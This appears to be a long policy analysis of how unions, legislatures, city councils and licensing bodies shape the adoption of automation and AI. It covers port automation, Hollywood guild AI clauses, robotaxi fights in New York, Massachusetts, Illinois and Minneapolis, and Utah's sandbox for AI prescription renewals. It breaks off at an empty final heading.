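Some large West Coast ports have not automated cargo handling, although employers there have had the right to automate since 2008. This suggests that union contracts are not the main obstacle. The US Government Accountability Office's *Port Infrastructure* (2024) reports that the ten largest US container ports all used some automation, such as gates that read truck and container information, but only four used automated equipment to move cargo. One of those four is Virginia, on the East Coast, which has automated yard cranes. Five of the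 ten ports are on the West Coast, so at least two of those five had not automated cargo handling.

Permission to automate matters little if the machines do not pay for themselves. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, compared automated and conventional terminals around the world in a 2021 report. Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021) reports that the Forum counted 53 terminals with some automation, about 4 percent of world capacity. The automated terminals were not generally more productive. A port's organization, specialization, location and size mattered more, according to Freight News. The Forum also found no fully automated container terminal, and none that had completely automated its ship-to-shore cranes. The ILA's strictest prohibition therefore covers something no port had built as of 2021.

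Later work has not produced a clear case for automation either. The UCLA Labor Center (2023) found that both terminal operators and union representatives doubted the efficiency gains, and it saw little evidence worldwide that large automation projects had earned a positive return. According to ECTRI's *New CENIT report on Automated Container Terminals*, the Spanish research center CENIT concluded that automated terminals could be more productive but that recent data point to lower productivity. Some caution is appropriate because CENIT also produced a study for two international dockworkers' federations with similar findings, according to PortNews' *Automation?*.

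Operators who have automated are more positive. *Container terminal automation*, a survey of such operators, found that most of the benefits they had assumed materialized, although results often differed from expectations. But these operators chose to automate, presumably where it looked most promising, and few managers like to call their own investment a mistake. GAO searched for studies published since 2018 and found too few to draw broad conclusions. In its interviews, some operators said automated cranes let them stack containers more densely, while others said the cranes were slower.

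The contract could still have an effect that the averages don't show. The Loadstar's *The paradoxes of port productivity* gives a rule of thumb that manual and fully automated terminals cost about the same to build and run over 30 years, with the automated terminal costing more at first and less later. When the totals are that close, even a modest staffing requirement can determine which is cheaper. Suppose a terminal staffs one crane position for 4,000 hours a year. At the top base wage, that position cost $156,000 a year before the strike and will cost $252,000 by the end of the contract. The raise increases the potential saving from removing the position, but the requirement for an operator on each crane takes much of that saving away. The contract may therefore prevent some projects that would otherwise be barely profitable.

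Other constraints on port automation would remain without the union. GAO lists labor agreements among the factors that operators consider, along with costs, profitability and priorities. S&P Global noted that half of the people it interviewed thought wider supply chain problems were more pressing than automation. A faster terminal does not deliver goods any sooner if the warehouses are full. But Caltrans, California's transportation department, warns that public rules requiring electric port equipment may lead terminals to automate sooner.

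The contract probably delays some yard equipment by months and rules out a few projects, but cost and port size explain more of the low level of automation. The union still has reason to fear automation. An ILWU-funded study found that it eliminated nearly 5 percent of about 13,000 jobs at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to SupplyChainBrain. Growth in trade can outweigh such losses, but several hundred jobs is a serious loss for a local union.

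### Writers: who gets the credit and the fee

AI was also an issue in the 2023 strikes by the Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Both bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios. Most of the AI terms in the resulting contracts concern consent, credit and pay, and neither union won a general ban on AI.

The writers' 2023 contract allows a studio to generate a screenplay with AI. The guild's summary of the contract, WGA (2023), states that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material," but "literary material" is the contract's term for the writing that earns a writer credit and pay. In an example from WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, a studio that hires a writer to revise an AI-generated screenplay must treat that person as the first writer and cannot pay only the lower fee for a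 rewrite. This rule removes much of the financial reason to start with an AI draft.

Under the contract, a writer may use AI only if the company consents, and the company cannot require a writer to use it. The company must also tell writers if any material it gives them is AI-generated.

The 2026 contract, which runs until May 1, 2030, keeps these terms and adds one about training. A company that licenses scripts to train a generative AI system must notify the guild and, if the guild asks, meet to discuss the license. The clause in WGA (2026) applies only when an unaffiliated company pays for the license and plans to train a public, commercially available system. A studio that trains an internal model on its own scripts does not appear to owe notice. The clause is one of the few union terms that cover building AI as well as using it, but it does not let the guild block a license.

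The AI terms changed only modestly, partly because the writers had other priorities. Health coverage was a main focus of the 2026 talks, and the guild expects the deal to add at least $321 million to its health fund, according to the WGA's summary. A union has limited bargaining power, and members who are short of work may care more about insurance than about a stronger AI clause.

### Actors: replicas and synthetic performers

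The actors' contracts distinguish two uses of AI. A digital replica imitates a particular actor, while a synthetic performer looks human but is not recognizable as any actual person. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes the older rules and the new ones, which run from July 2026 through June 2030.

| Use of AI | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
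|---|---|---|
| Replica that the producer did not create | Actor's consent; pay open to negotiation | Consent and at least the daily minimum, plus payments for reuse where a human performance would earn them |
| Replica that dubs a performance into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts on or after July 1, 2027 |
| Synthetic performer in a human role | Notice to the union and bargaining | The same, on a strict schedule, and the performer must bring "significant additional value" |

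The producers also agreed to notify the union about certain licenses for AI training, as they did with the writers. The two sides reached the deal on May 2, almost two months before the old contract expired, so there was no strike this time. SAG-AFTRA members ratified it with 91.4 percent in favor, Screen Daily reported.

The rule on synthetic performers comes closest to a veto. SAG-AFTRA had been expected to ask studios to pay as much for a synthetic performer as an actor would have earned, but studio sources called this unacceptable, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. The studios instead agreed to show that a synthetic performer brings "significant additional value" compared with both a human actor and a replica of one. If the union disagrees, it can go to arbitration and seek damages greater than the actor's pay. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator,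 expects the process to take about a month, which a producer would have to build into the filming schedule.

The contract does not define "significant additional value." Crabtree-Ireland argues that this uncertainty will itself discourage studios. It may at first, but a lenient early ruling would show other producers what the clause allows, so the clause is likely to deter them most before anyone tests it.

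Another 2026 term bars producers from using an actor's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. Without that rule, a studio might keep filming with replicas of striking actors. AI can weaken a union's veto in this way even before it replaces many workers, because a strike costs the studio less when production can continue. The rule does not mention synthetic performers, so studios might have more room to use them, subject to the separate test.

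### Producers outside the contract

The writers' AI terms apply only to projects where a producer hires a guild writer under the contract, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. Independent companies that make videos with AI and employ no union members have not agreed to these terms, nor have AI companies that train on films and scripts without a license from a studio. The studios also have some freedom in newer formats. If they begin producing very short dramas for phones on more than an experimental basis, SAG-AFTRA may ask to negotiate terms. If those talks fail, the union may publish recommendations for actors who negotiate individually.

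The main difference from the docks is that a producer outside the Hollywood contracts can send a video straight to viewers, while a shipping line outside the ILA's contract still has to bring its containers through a port where the union works. Strict terms may therefore move some work to producers outside the contracts instead of preventing it, much as the woolen trade left the West of England when workers there resisted machines.

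The guilds have responded by seeking influence elsewhere. In October 2026 the WGA joined court briefs supporting *The New York Times* in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI over AI training. A ruling against the companies could affect developers that no union contract covers.

### Universities and hospitals

Some university unions have obtained more direct job protection. The American Federation of Teachers lists recent examples. Under a 2026 agreement at Eastern Illinois University, no union position "shall be eliminated through layoffs" as a direct result of generative AI. The City University of New York agreed that the teacher of every course will hold an instructional staff title, which in practice requires a human instructor.

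The Eastern Illinois clause is strong by the standards of union contracts, but it still leaves the university ways to shrink its staff. It could decline to replace people who retire, or cut a program for budget reasons and use AI to cover some of the work later. The union would then have to prove that AI was the direct cause. Most of the other clauses on the AFT's list are weaker. Brown University has to notify its postdoctoral researchers' union of AI policies that affect working conditions and discuss them with the union. Oregon State University agreed to a joint committee. These terms give the unions information and a chance to be heard, but the employer still makes the final decision.

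Legislatures can extend such protections to people without a contract. An Illinois law requires the colleges it covers to have a qualified faculty member teach each course and forbids them to use AI as the only source of instruction. A union that gets its rule into law does not have to renegotiate it when the contract expires.

In Ontario, Canada, employers have resisted even a duty to give notice. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union asked for contract language requiring hospitals to tell it whenever they anticipated using AI. The case went to interest arbitration, in which a panel sets the contract terms that the two sides could not agree on. Ontario hospital workers depend on this procedure because they may not strike. On August 17, 2026, a three-member board rejected the proposal, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining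 table* (2026). The decision covered about 14,000 employees at 57 hospitals.

The board reasoned that the existing article on technological change was broad enough to include AI. This was a limited defeat for the union, because it can cite the ruling if a hospital later claims that the article does not apply to an AI system. The union can raise the issue again when the contract expires on March 31, 2027, and it is bringing AI proposals to almost every other negotiation in the province.

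### How many workers these clauses can reach

In 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 9.9 percent of American wage and salary workers belonged to a union. The share was 32.2 percent in the public sector and 5.9 percent in the private sector. Union contracts cover about 11 percent of workers because they also apply to some nonmembers. Without new organizing, AI clauses could reach at most that share, and many contracts contain no such clause. Membership is especially low in finance and in professional and technical services, where much of the work is the writing, analysis and programming that AI now does well.

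In France and Austria, industry-wide collective agreements cover more than nine in ten workers, so one clause could affect far more employers than in the United States. To increase US coverage, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (2026) recommends legislation such as the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to organize. For now, most American workers who want to restrict AI in their jobs have no union contract they could use to do so. Drivers' unions usually have no contract with robotaxi operators, so they have turned to legislatures instead.

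## Robotaxis: statehouses, city councils and drivers' unions

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Most of those in the United States belong to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet. Waymo carries passengers without a driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles and Atlanta, but cannot do so in New York, Boston or Chicago. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how institutions affect the use of AI, because the law differs from place to place while the technology stays much the same. The experiment is imperfect because the laws were not assigned at random. Phoenix, where Waymo first opened to the public, had dry weather and wide streets as well as a friendly state government.

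### New York

New York's traffic law requires drivers to keep at least one hand on the steering wheel while the car is moving. The rule predates self-driving cars, but a taxi without a driver cannot comply with it. Companies may test automated cars if a person sits in the driver's seat, and Waymo did so in New York City under a city permit.

In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul used her budget to propose an exception that would have let companies apply to run pilot services with no human operator in the car, according to Bloomberg's *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026). The plan excluded New York City. Other municipalities could have opted in, the state Department of Motor Vehicles would have set the conditions, and each company it selected would have paid $1 million, according to Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs*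 (2026).

Labor unions and street safety advocates were skeptical, and two legislators sponsored a bill to ban robotaxis. Some business groups and disability advocates wanted the pilots. An economic development group argued that robotaxis could serve parts of the state too spread out for good public transit. On February 19, before either legislative chamber published its response to the budget, Hochul withdrew the proposal. Her spokesperson said "the support was not there to advance this proposal." One sponsor of the ban, Assembly Member Karines Reyes, told Streetsblog that she and her colleagues had not even met to discuss it.

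The plan would not have put any robotaxis in New York City, where most of the drivers who feared for their jobs work. The drivers probably saw the upstate pilots as a first step, and Waymo did want to expand into all five boroughs.

Uber had interests on both sides. It supports the Independent Drivers Guild, which backs the ban and welcomed the withdrawal, but it also sells Waymo rides through its app in Austin and Atlanta. Streetsblog reports that Uber had spent more than $3 million on advertisements for Hochul's car insurance plan and that its chief executive had donated to her. None of this proves that Uber asked her to drop the robotaxi pilots.

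Waymo's New York City permit expired on March 31. The permit covered only tests with a driver present, so no passenger lost a ride, but the company was now further from offering a service in New York than it had been in January. In June, Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, blamed Mayor Zohran Mamdani, the taxi lobby and labor unions, and called the reason political, not technical. Popa is right about why a service would be illegal. Whether Waymo's cars could handle Manhattan in January without a driver is a separate question, and tests with a driver can only partly answer it.

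### Massachusetts and Illinois

Massachusetts followed a similar course with less publicity. Governor Maura Healey's administration had planned to legalize driverless ride services in the Mass Wins Act, an economic development bill. It dropped the provision in the spring, after the state's economic development secretary met labor leaders, including some from the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 drivers and is the first union of its kind in the country. The public learned of this on November 30, when the *Boston Globe* reported it, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026). The secretary's statement to the *Globe* mentioned only the value of hearing from labor, employers and communities, so the union's influence has been reported but not officially confirmed.

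The drivers have kept up the pressure. Petersen (2026) reports in *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* that in October they rallied against the company and several groups testified about the economic and safety risks.

The governors dropped these proposals without a vote in either state's legislature, because they expected to lose or thought winning would not be worth it. Swiss governments likewise dropped compulsory health insurance under the threat of a referendum. A count of defeated bills would therefore miss two of the most important decisions on robotaxis in 2026.

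Illinois at least has a bill, which State Representative Kam Buckner introduced early in 2026 to create a pilot with a limited number of cars. In mid-November it was still in the House Rules Committee (Shepherd, 2026, *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*). Waymo lobbied for the bill in public, and on November 19, the last day of the legislature's short fall session, the company was still running a paid advertisement on Capitol Fax, *It's time to bring safer rides to Illinois* (2026).

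Illinois unions strongly oppose robotaxis. In the spring, one of them, the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), also helped pass a law that lets rideshare drivers unionize. The law may have a lasting effect because it gives a scattered workforce a permanent organization. Carollo and colleagues found that states became more likely to regulate an occupation soon after its practitioners formed an association, and drivers in Illinois and Massachusetts are now at that stage.

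Other groups in Chicago are less hostile. The Active Transportation Alliance, which promotes walking, cycling and transit, told Shepherd that robotaxis could help on the South and West sides, where long stretches have no trains or buses. It also worries about traffic and wants cities to have some control of their own.

### Minneapolis

Minnesota has no law on automated cars, so opponents in Minneapolis had to pass a restriction rather than block a bill. Four city council members proposed an ordinance that would require a licensed driver in every robotaxi as a "safety monitor." The monitor would have immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator and earn at least the minimum wage. No other American city had proposed such a rule, according to *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026). The ordinance would have taken effect in October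 2027.

Waymo called the ordinance a "de facto ban," and the economics support that description. If a monitor costs $20 an hour and a taxi completes two rides an hour, the monitor adds $10 to the cost of each ride, on top of the price of the sensors and computers meant to replace the driver. Railroads could adopt diesel locomotives even with a fireman aboard because diesels also saved money on fuel and repairs. A robotaxi may be safer than an ordinary taxi, but its main financial advantage is that the operator doesn't have to pay a driver.

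The Minneapolis council approved the ordinance on October 1, and Mayor Jacob Frey explained his veto on television the next day (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). Frey called it a back-door ban and asked for "thoughtful regulation for safety." On October 15, seven council members voted to override him and five voted against, but an override needed nine votes (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). Supporters promised to try again. The same week, the council in neighboring St. Paul told its planning commission to study automated vehicles and suggest rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protection (MPR News, 2026, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*).

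Seven of the twelve members who voted in Minneapolis opposed driverless service but lost, while opponents in New York won without a vote. In both places, the side that preferred the existing law had the advantage, as Tsebelis's theory predicts.

### Where robotaxis run

By October 30, 2026, Waymo operated in 15 American cities and listed 15 more as "up next" (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Some reports give a lower number because they count metropolitan areas. On November 17 a company spokesperson said Waymo was giving "over half a million" rides a week. FutureSearch, a forecasting site that collects these announcements, notes that Waymo first reported 500,000 in late March. The site estimates that the true figure is now between 550,000 and 700,000, because the fleet and the miles driven have both grown since then.

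The states that let robotaxis in early did so in different ways. Arizona welcomed self-driving cars by executive order in 2015, and Texas passed a law in 2017 that stops its cities from regulating them. California is stricter and requires robotaxi companies to get permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), either of which can attach conditions. The table adds up Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet in September 2026, which Herger (2026) reproduces in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. It leaves out San Diego and Tampa, which had only just opened.

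| State | Cities | Waymo vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| California | San Francisco, Los Angeles | More than 2,100 |
| Arizona | Phoenix | More than 500 |
| Texas | Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio | More than 450 |
| Florida | Miami, Orlando | More than 250 |
| Georgia | Atlanta | More than 200 |
| Tennessee | Nashville | More than 100 |
| Colorado | Denver | Dozens |

California has more than half the robotaxi fleet even though Texas regulates robotaxis more lightly, which suggests that light regulation is not the main thing that attracts them. California's cities are large markets and Waymo's headquarters are nearby, so this doesn't prove that strict permits help, but it does suggest that they need not do much harm. The important difference between California and New York may be that a company can get a decision from an agency in California but needs a new law in New York.

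Waymo's San Diego launch shows how quickly service can follow approval. The CPUC agreed in mid-August to let the company expand there and elsewhere (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By September 2, Waymo was opening rides to the public in San Diego, Denver and Tampa (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The CPUC's approval was probably the last thing holding up the San Diego service.

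### How much of the market the law closes

Population gives a rough estimate of how much of the American taxi and ride-hailing market is off limits. New York, Illinois and Massachusetts have about 12 percent of the country's people. If those people take as many rides as other Americans, the three states make up 12 percent of the market. They probably take more, because New York City, Chicago and Boston are dense and many residents have no car. If they ride twice as often, the share is

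(0.12 × 2) ÷ (0.12 × 2 + 0.88) ≈ 21 percent.

The law in these three states therefore closes off roughly an eighth to a fifth of the national market. Adding other states that forbid driverless service or do not clearly allow it would raise the estimate.

Most of the market is open to robotaxis, but they had less than 1 percent of American ridesharing in 2025, according to Rogelberg, who also reports a Goldman Sachs projection of about 8 percent by 2030. They could reach 8 percent without entering the three closed states if they won about one in ten rides elsewhere. The law may be the whole reason a passenger in Brooklyn can't hail a robotaxi, but it explains much less of the low national share.

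### Mapping, weather and vehicles

Before Waymo opens in a city, people drive its cars around to map the streets. The company can sometimes go from mapping to paid rides in a few months, but progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules on robotaxis, according to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*. Waymo can do some of this work while a bill is stalled, and it has been mapping Chicago since February 2026. If Illinois legalized robotaxis, Waymo could open there sooner than if it had waited to start mapping.

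Snow may be a bigger obstacle in Chicago and Minneapolis. Waymo is surveying Chicago with the Ojai, a van-like model built for winter conditions. The company began testing in the Twin Cities in November 2025 with fewer than ten cars, and nearly a year later it had not carried a customer, although no state law prevented it. This suggests that a northern city like New York might have had no robotaxis in 2026 even with a friendlier legislature. Denver, where Waymo opened in September, will provide better evidence by spring. Ordinary storms are still a problem too, and bad weather interrupted service in the San Francisco Bay Area from November 23 to 25, according to FutureSearch.

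Vehicles were scarce too, at least until recently. Waymo had about 4,000 in October and hopes to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. While the fleet is small, Waymo can use cars in Houston that it cannot use in Boston, so a state ban mainly changes where rides take place. With 20,000 cars, Waymo may run short of good places to use them, and it would then lose more rides to the same ban.

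Money is another limit on deployment. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, though the division also has other businesses. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October, so it can afford to lose money for some time. It also still relies on human labor. Remote staff helped its cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about four times for every 100 rides.

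### Are robotaxis safer?

Waymo's main argument to legislators is that its cars crash less. In February, Waymo (2026) reported 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles without a human driver, and the company raised the figure to 95 percent in a November advertisement in Illinois. It compares its crashes per mile with an estimated rate for human drivers in the areas where it operates. This is better than a comparison with all American driving, which would include rural highways and icy roads where Waymo does not go.

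Such percentages are based on small numbers because serious crashes are rare. If human drivers would have had 30 over the same distance, a 90 percent reduction means that Waymo had three. Two more would have cut the reduction to 83 percent, which is still large. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so 127 million miles is far too few to measure a difference in deaths. Many robotaxis also drive around with no occupant to hurt, which lowers injuries per mile even if the car drives no better than a person.

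Rogelberg reports that a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, also found that Waymo had a lower rate of crash involvement than human drivers. In California, Waymo reported 201 collisions to the CPUC over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, an improvement on the 291 collisions over fewer miles in the previous quarter. These figures are a poor basis for comparison with human drivers, because the CPUC counts every contact, however minor, and people do not report every scrape.

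Crash rates also leave out some robotaxi failures, such as blocking a street or delaying an ambulance without a collision. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars blocked streets where the traffic lights had gone dark. The US Department of Transportation has warned developers about cars that get in the way of police, fire trucks and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

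On November 11, 2026, the California DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving after three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. The agency also cited a separate incident involving highway patrol vehicles. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the DMV called the repeated intrusions an imminent hazard and noted that they had continued despite an earlier restriction and attempts to fix the problem after similar incidents in May. The restriction stays in place until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault.

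The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second freeway halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A safety finding in one state thus affected passengers in three others, while New York's refusal to legalize robotaxis had no such effect outside the state.

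Waymo resumed freeway driving at the end of July, after the first halt had lasted more than two months. Hubbard calculates that its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, down from 315,000 in June, and then reached a record 357,000 in September. Other things changed over the summer, so the halt may not explain the whole dip. Still, the restriction seems to have slowed Waymo's growth for a few months while leaving most of its service intact. California could respond to a specific danger without banning robotaxis because it already had a permit to amend.

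### Traffic and jobs

Waymo's figures partly support the worry about traffic. In the third quarter, 47.9 percent of its miles in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 percent the quarter before. Dividing total miles by rides gives about 8.2 miles per ride, although the average passenger traveled only 4.25. Someone driving their own car would have added little more than 4.25 miles. The fair comparison is with other taxis, though, and their human drivers also travel empty between fares. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing cars for new territory, in which case the share of empty miles should fall.

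The SEIU estimates that each automated vehicle replaces about four human jobs. By its own count, Waymo had 4,488 vehicles in November and gave a little over 500,000 rides a week, or about 111 per vehicle. Split among four drivers, that is about 28 rides each, which is plausible for part-time work but too few for a full-time job. The estimate also assumes that every robotaxi passenger would otherwise have ridden with a human driver. Still, at the union's ratio, a Chicago fleet as large as San Francisco's would replace about 4,800 jobs, many of them part-time, while Waymo promises Illinois "hundreds" of full-time jobs.

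Uber has offered more encouraging evidence. According to Molla's *Uber says it's doing better in markets where it has autonomous vehicles*, its chief executive said in 2025 that drivers' earnings in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta had outpaced those in the rest of the country. But Waymo then had only dozens of cars in Atlanta and a little over 100 in Austin, too few to displace many drivers. Uber also has a commercial interest in reassuring drivers.

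Even if robotaxis create more value than drivers lose, drivers have no obvious way to claim a share of it. Dockworkers could demand money for accepting automation because their employers needed their labor. Waymo does not need rideshare drivers, and the $1 million fee in Hochul's plan was for permission to operate, not to compensate drivers. The Minneapolis ordinance would have kept some drivers employed, but only by removing most of the reason to run a robotaxi.

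### Federal preemption

Congress could override the states but has not. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states from setting their own standards for the design and performance of automated vehicles, but the bill died in the Senate. Even if it had passed, it might not have opened New York to robotaxis, because it would have left licensing and traffic law mostly to the states. A newer bill, the Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act, is meant to keep vehicle safety rules consistent across the country. The American Trucking Associations endorsed it in August 2026 (Guthrie, 2026, *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations*).

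Other groups besides drivers' unions could also lose from a national market. In an opinion column, *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) argues that the biggest obstacle is the industry that profits from car accidents. In New York, Massachusetts and Illinois, however, news reports describe a much larger role for drivers and their unions.

The Trump administration has proposed dropping the federal requirement for brake pedals in highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. The head of the federal auto safety agency said in July that it would "absolutely" consider doing the same for steering wheels, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026). These changes would make robotaxis cheaper to build but would not make them legal in a state that requires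 a driver.

A third federal project may matter more to the states. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration is working on safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. Federal vehicle standards generally displace state standards on the same aspect of performance. A federal rule on how a robotaxi must handle a construction zone could limit what California may demand, but New York could still require someone to keep a hand on the wheel.

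## Medical licensing: AI prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI chatbot from Doctronic, a health technology company, to renew their prescriptions. State law reserves this task for licensed professionals. Robotaxi companies can't operate in New York until its legislature changes the law, but Doctronic needed no new law because Utah's legislature had already created an office that can suspend rules for one AI company at a time. Utah's medical licensing board found out about the service after it had opened.

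### Who may prescribe

American states license medical practitioners, and each profession's scope of practice determines whether its members may prescribe. Renewing a prescription counts as prescribing. A pharmacist can dispense the refills a prescription already allows, but once they run out, a licensed prescriber generally has to authorize more, as Mello (2026) explains in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, thinks this creates a real problem, because some patients cannot reach or afford a doctor, and doctors who answer renewal requests by email do the work unpaid.

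As an exception, most states let pharmacists supply an emergency refill when they cannot reach the prescriber, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). In Utah, the refill can cover 30 days or match the quantity last dispensed.

States license medical practitioners, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. An AI system that prescribes could fall under either. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives consider their product part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Some experts think the product falls under the FDA's authority because it directly affects medical decisions. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that the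 FDA declined to comment and called the issue outside its purview. The FDA may therefore have a veto that it has chosen not to use. If it changed its position, Utah's waiver would not protect Doctronic, because a state can waive only its own rules.

### What Utah agreed not to enforce

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a regulatory sandbox for AI in any industry. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can suspend a rule only if the agency that regulates the field also signs. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

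The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) still has "draft" in its title, but the office, the division and the company signed it in October 2025, a little over two months before the launch. For 12 months, the division promised not to enforce:

- the ban on unlicensed practice, when Doctronic's AI authorizes a renewal;
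- certain telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients;
- the rules on professional conduct, against a physician who is the named prescriber for an AI renewal but has no direct contact with the patient.

Privacy law still applies, and patients can still sue. It is less clear which doctor, if any, is accountable to the state for a bad renewal. Every renewal is issued under a physician's license, and the office says in its published answers that the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched." That is hard to reconcile with the promise not to enforce conduct rules against a doctor whose only role is to put their name on the AI's decision.

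Doctronic added to the confusion by asserting in its terms of service that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the office called for Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and exempt renewals from the cap. The office now prohibits companies in the sandbox from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves.

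A patient who wants a renewal first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that records which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. The chatbot then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent medical events. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves another 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician. Medical Economics (2026) reported a fee of $4 per renewal, which Doctronic's executives hope insurers will eventually cover.

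Mello counts 192 drugs in the program, including common treatments for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes and depression. The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose. The list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the office, drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Even so, the original list included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and in May the office proposed requiring current laboratory results before Doctronic could keep renewing them.

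Human review was supposed to decrease in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician would check every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician would check every decision afterward. Doctronic would then review only 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The office has since tightened the first phase by requiring physicians to check 250 renewals for each group of medications. If the groups match the nine or so classes on the original drug list, physicians would check about 2,250 renewals before the whole list reaches the second phase. Until then, the AI saves patients a trip but saves physicians less work than the company hopes, and the $4 fee covers little of a physician's time. The physician checks resemble the safety monitor that Minneapolis wanted in robotaxis, except that Utah plans to end them.

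### The medical board asks for a halt

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter that recommended suspending the program immediately, "pending further discussion." They had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgment about dose, side effects and interactions, and that people with medical backgrounds should review such proposals before they take effect.

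The heads of the division and the AI office refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They said the program already met the standard of care because several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and a physician was still approving every renewal. They reminded the board that it served "in an advisory capacity" and objected that its members should have agreed on their letter in a public meeting.

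Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that officials had essentially confirmed the program was going ahead "and no, you don't have a say in it." Smith was speaking only for himself. None of the five AI specialists who oversee the program is a doctor, according to the report carried by ABC News. This is consistent with the state's account, because the office consulted clinicians but did not let them make the decision.

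The law required the division's signature but not the board's, so the board had no veto even though it deals with medical licensing. Immergut's explanation of why Swedish doctors lost applies here too. Utah's physicians had expertise and a nearly united board, but there was no stage at which they could stop the agreement. The legislature had settled this in 2024, when it set up the sandbox for all industries, long before a prescribing chatbot was at issue. A general law of that kind is probably easier to pass than a bill to let software prescribe, which would have given the medical profession something specific to oppose.

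The board gained some influence after the refusal in April. Its members had publicly criticized particular drugs on the list, and the office removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache medicine. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals, but none of these changes lets the board stop a pilot.

The board's professional self-interest is hard to separate from its concern about safety. The letter described refills as a task for properly licensed practitioners, which is what a profession protecting its own work would say. But the members also offered to help find safe ways to use AI, and they did not ask for a permanent ban. Their complaint about being left out would have been reasonable however good the software was.

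### The first results

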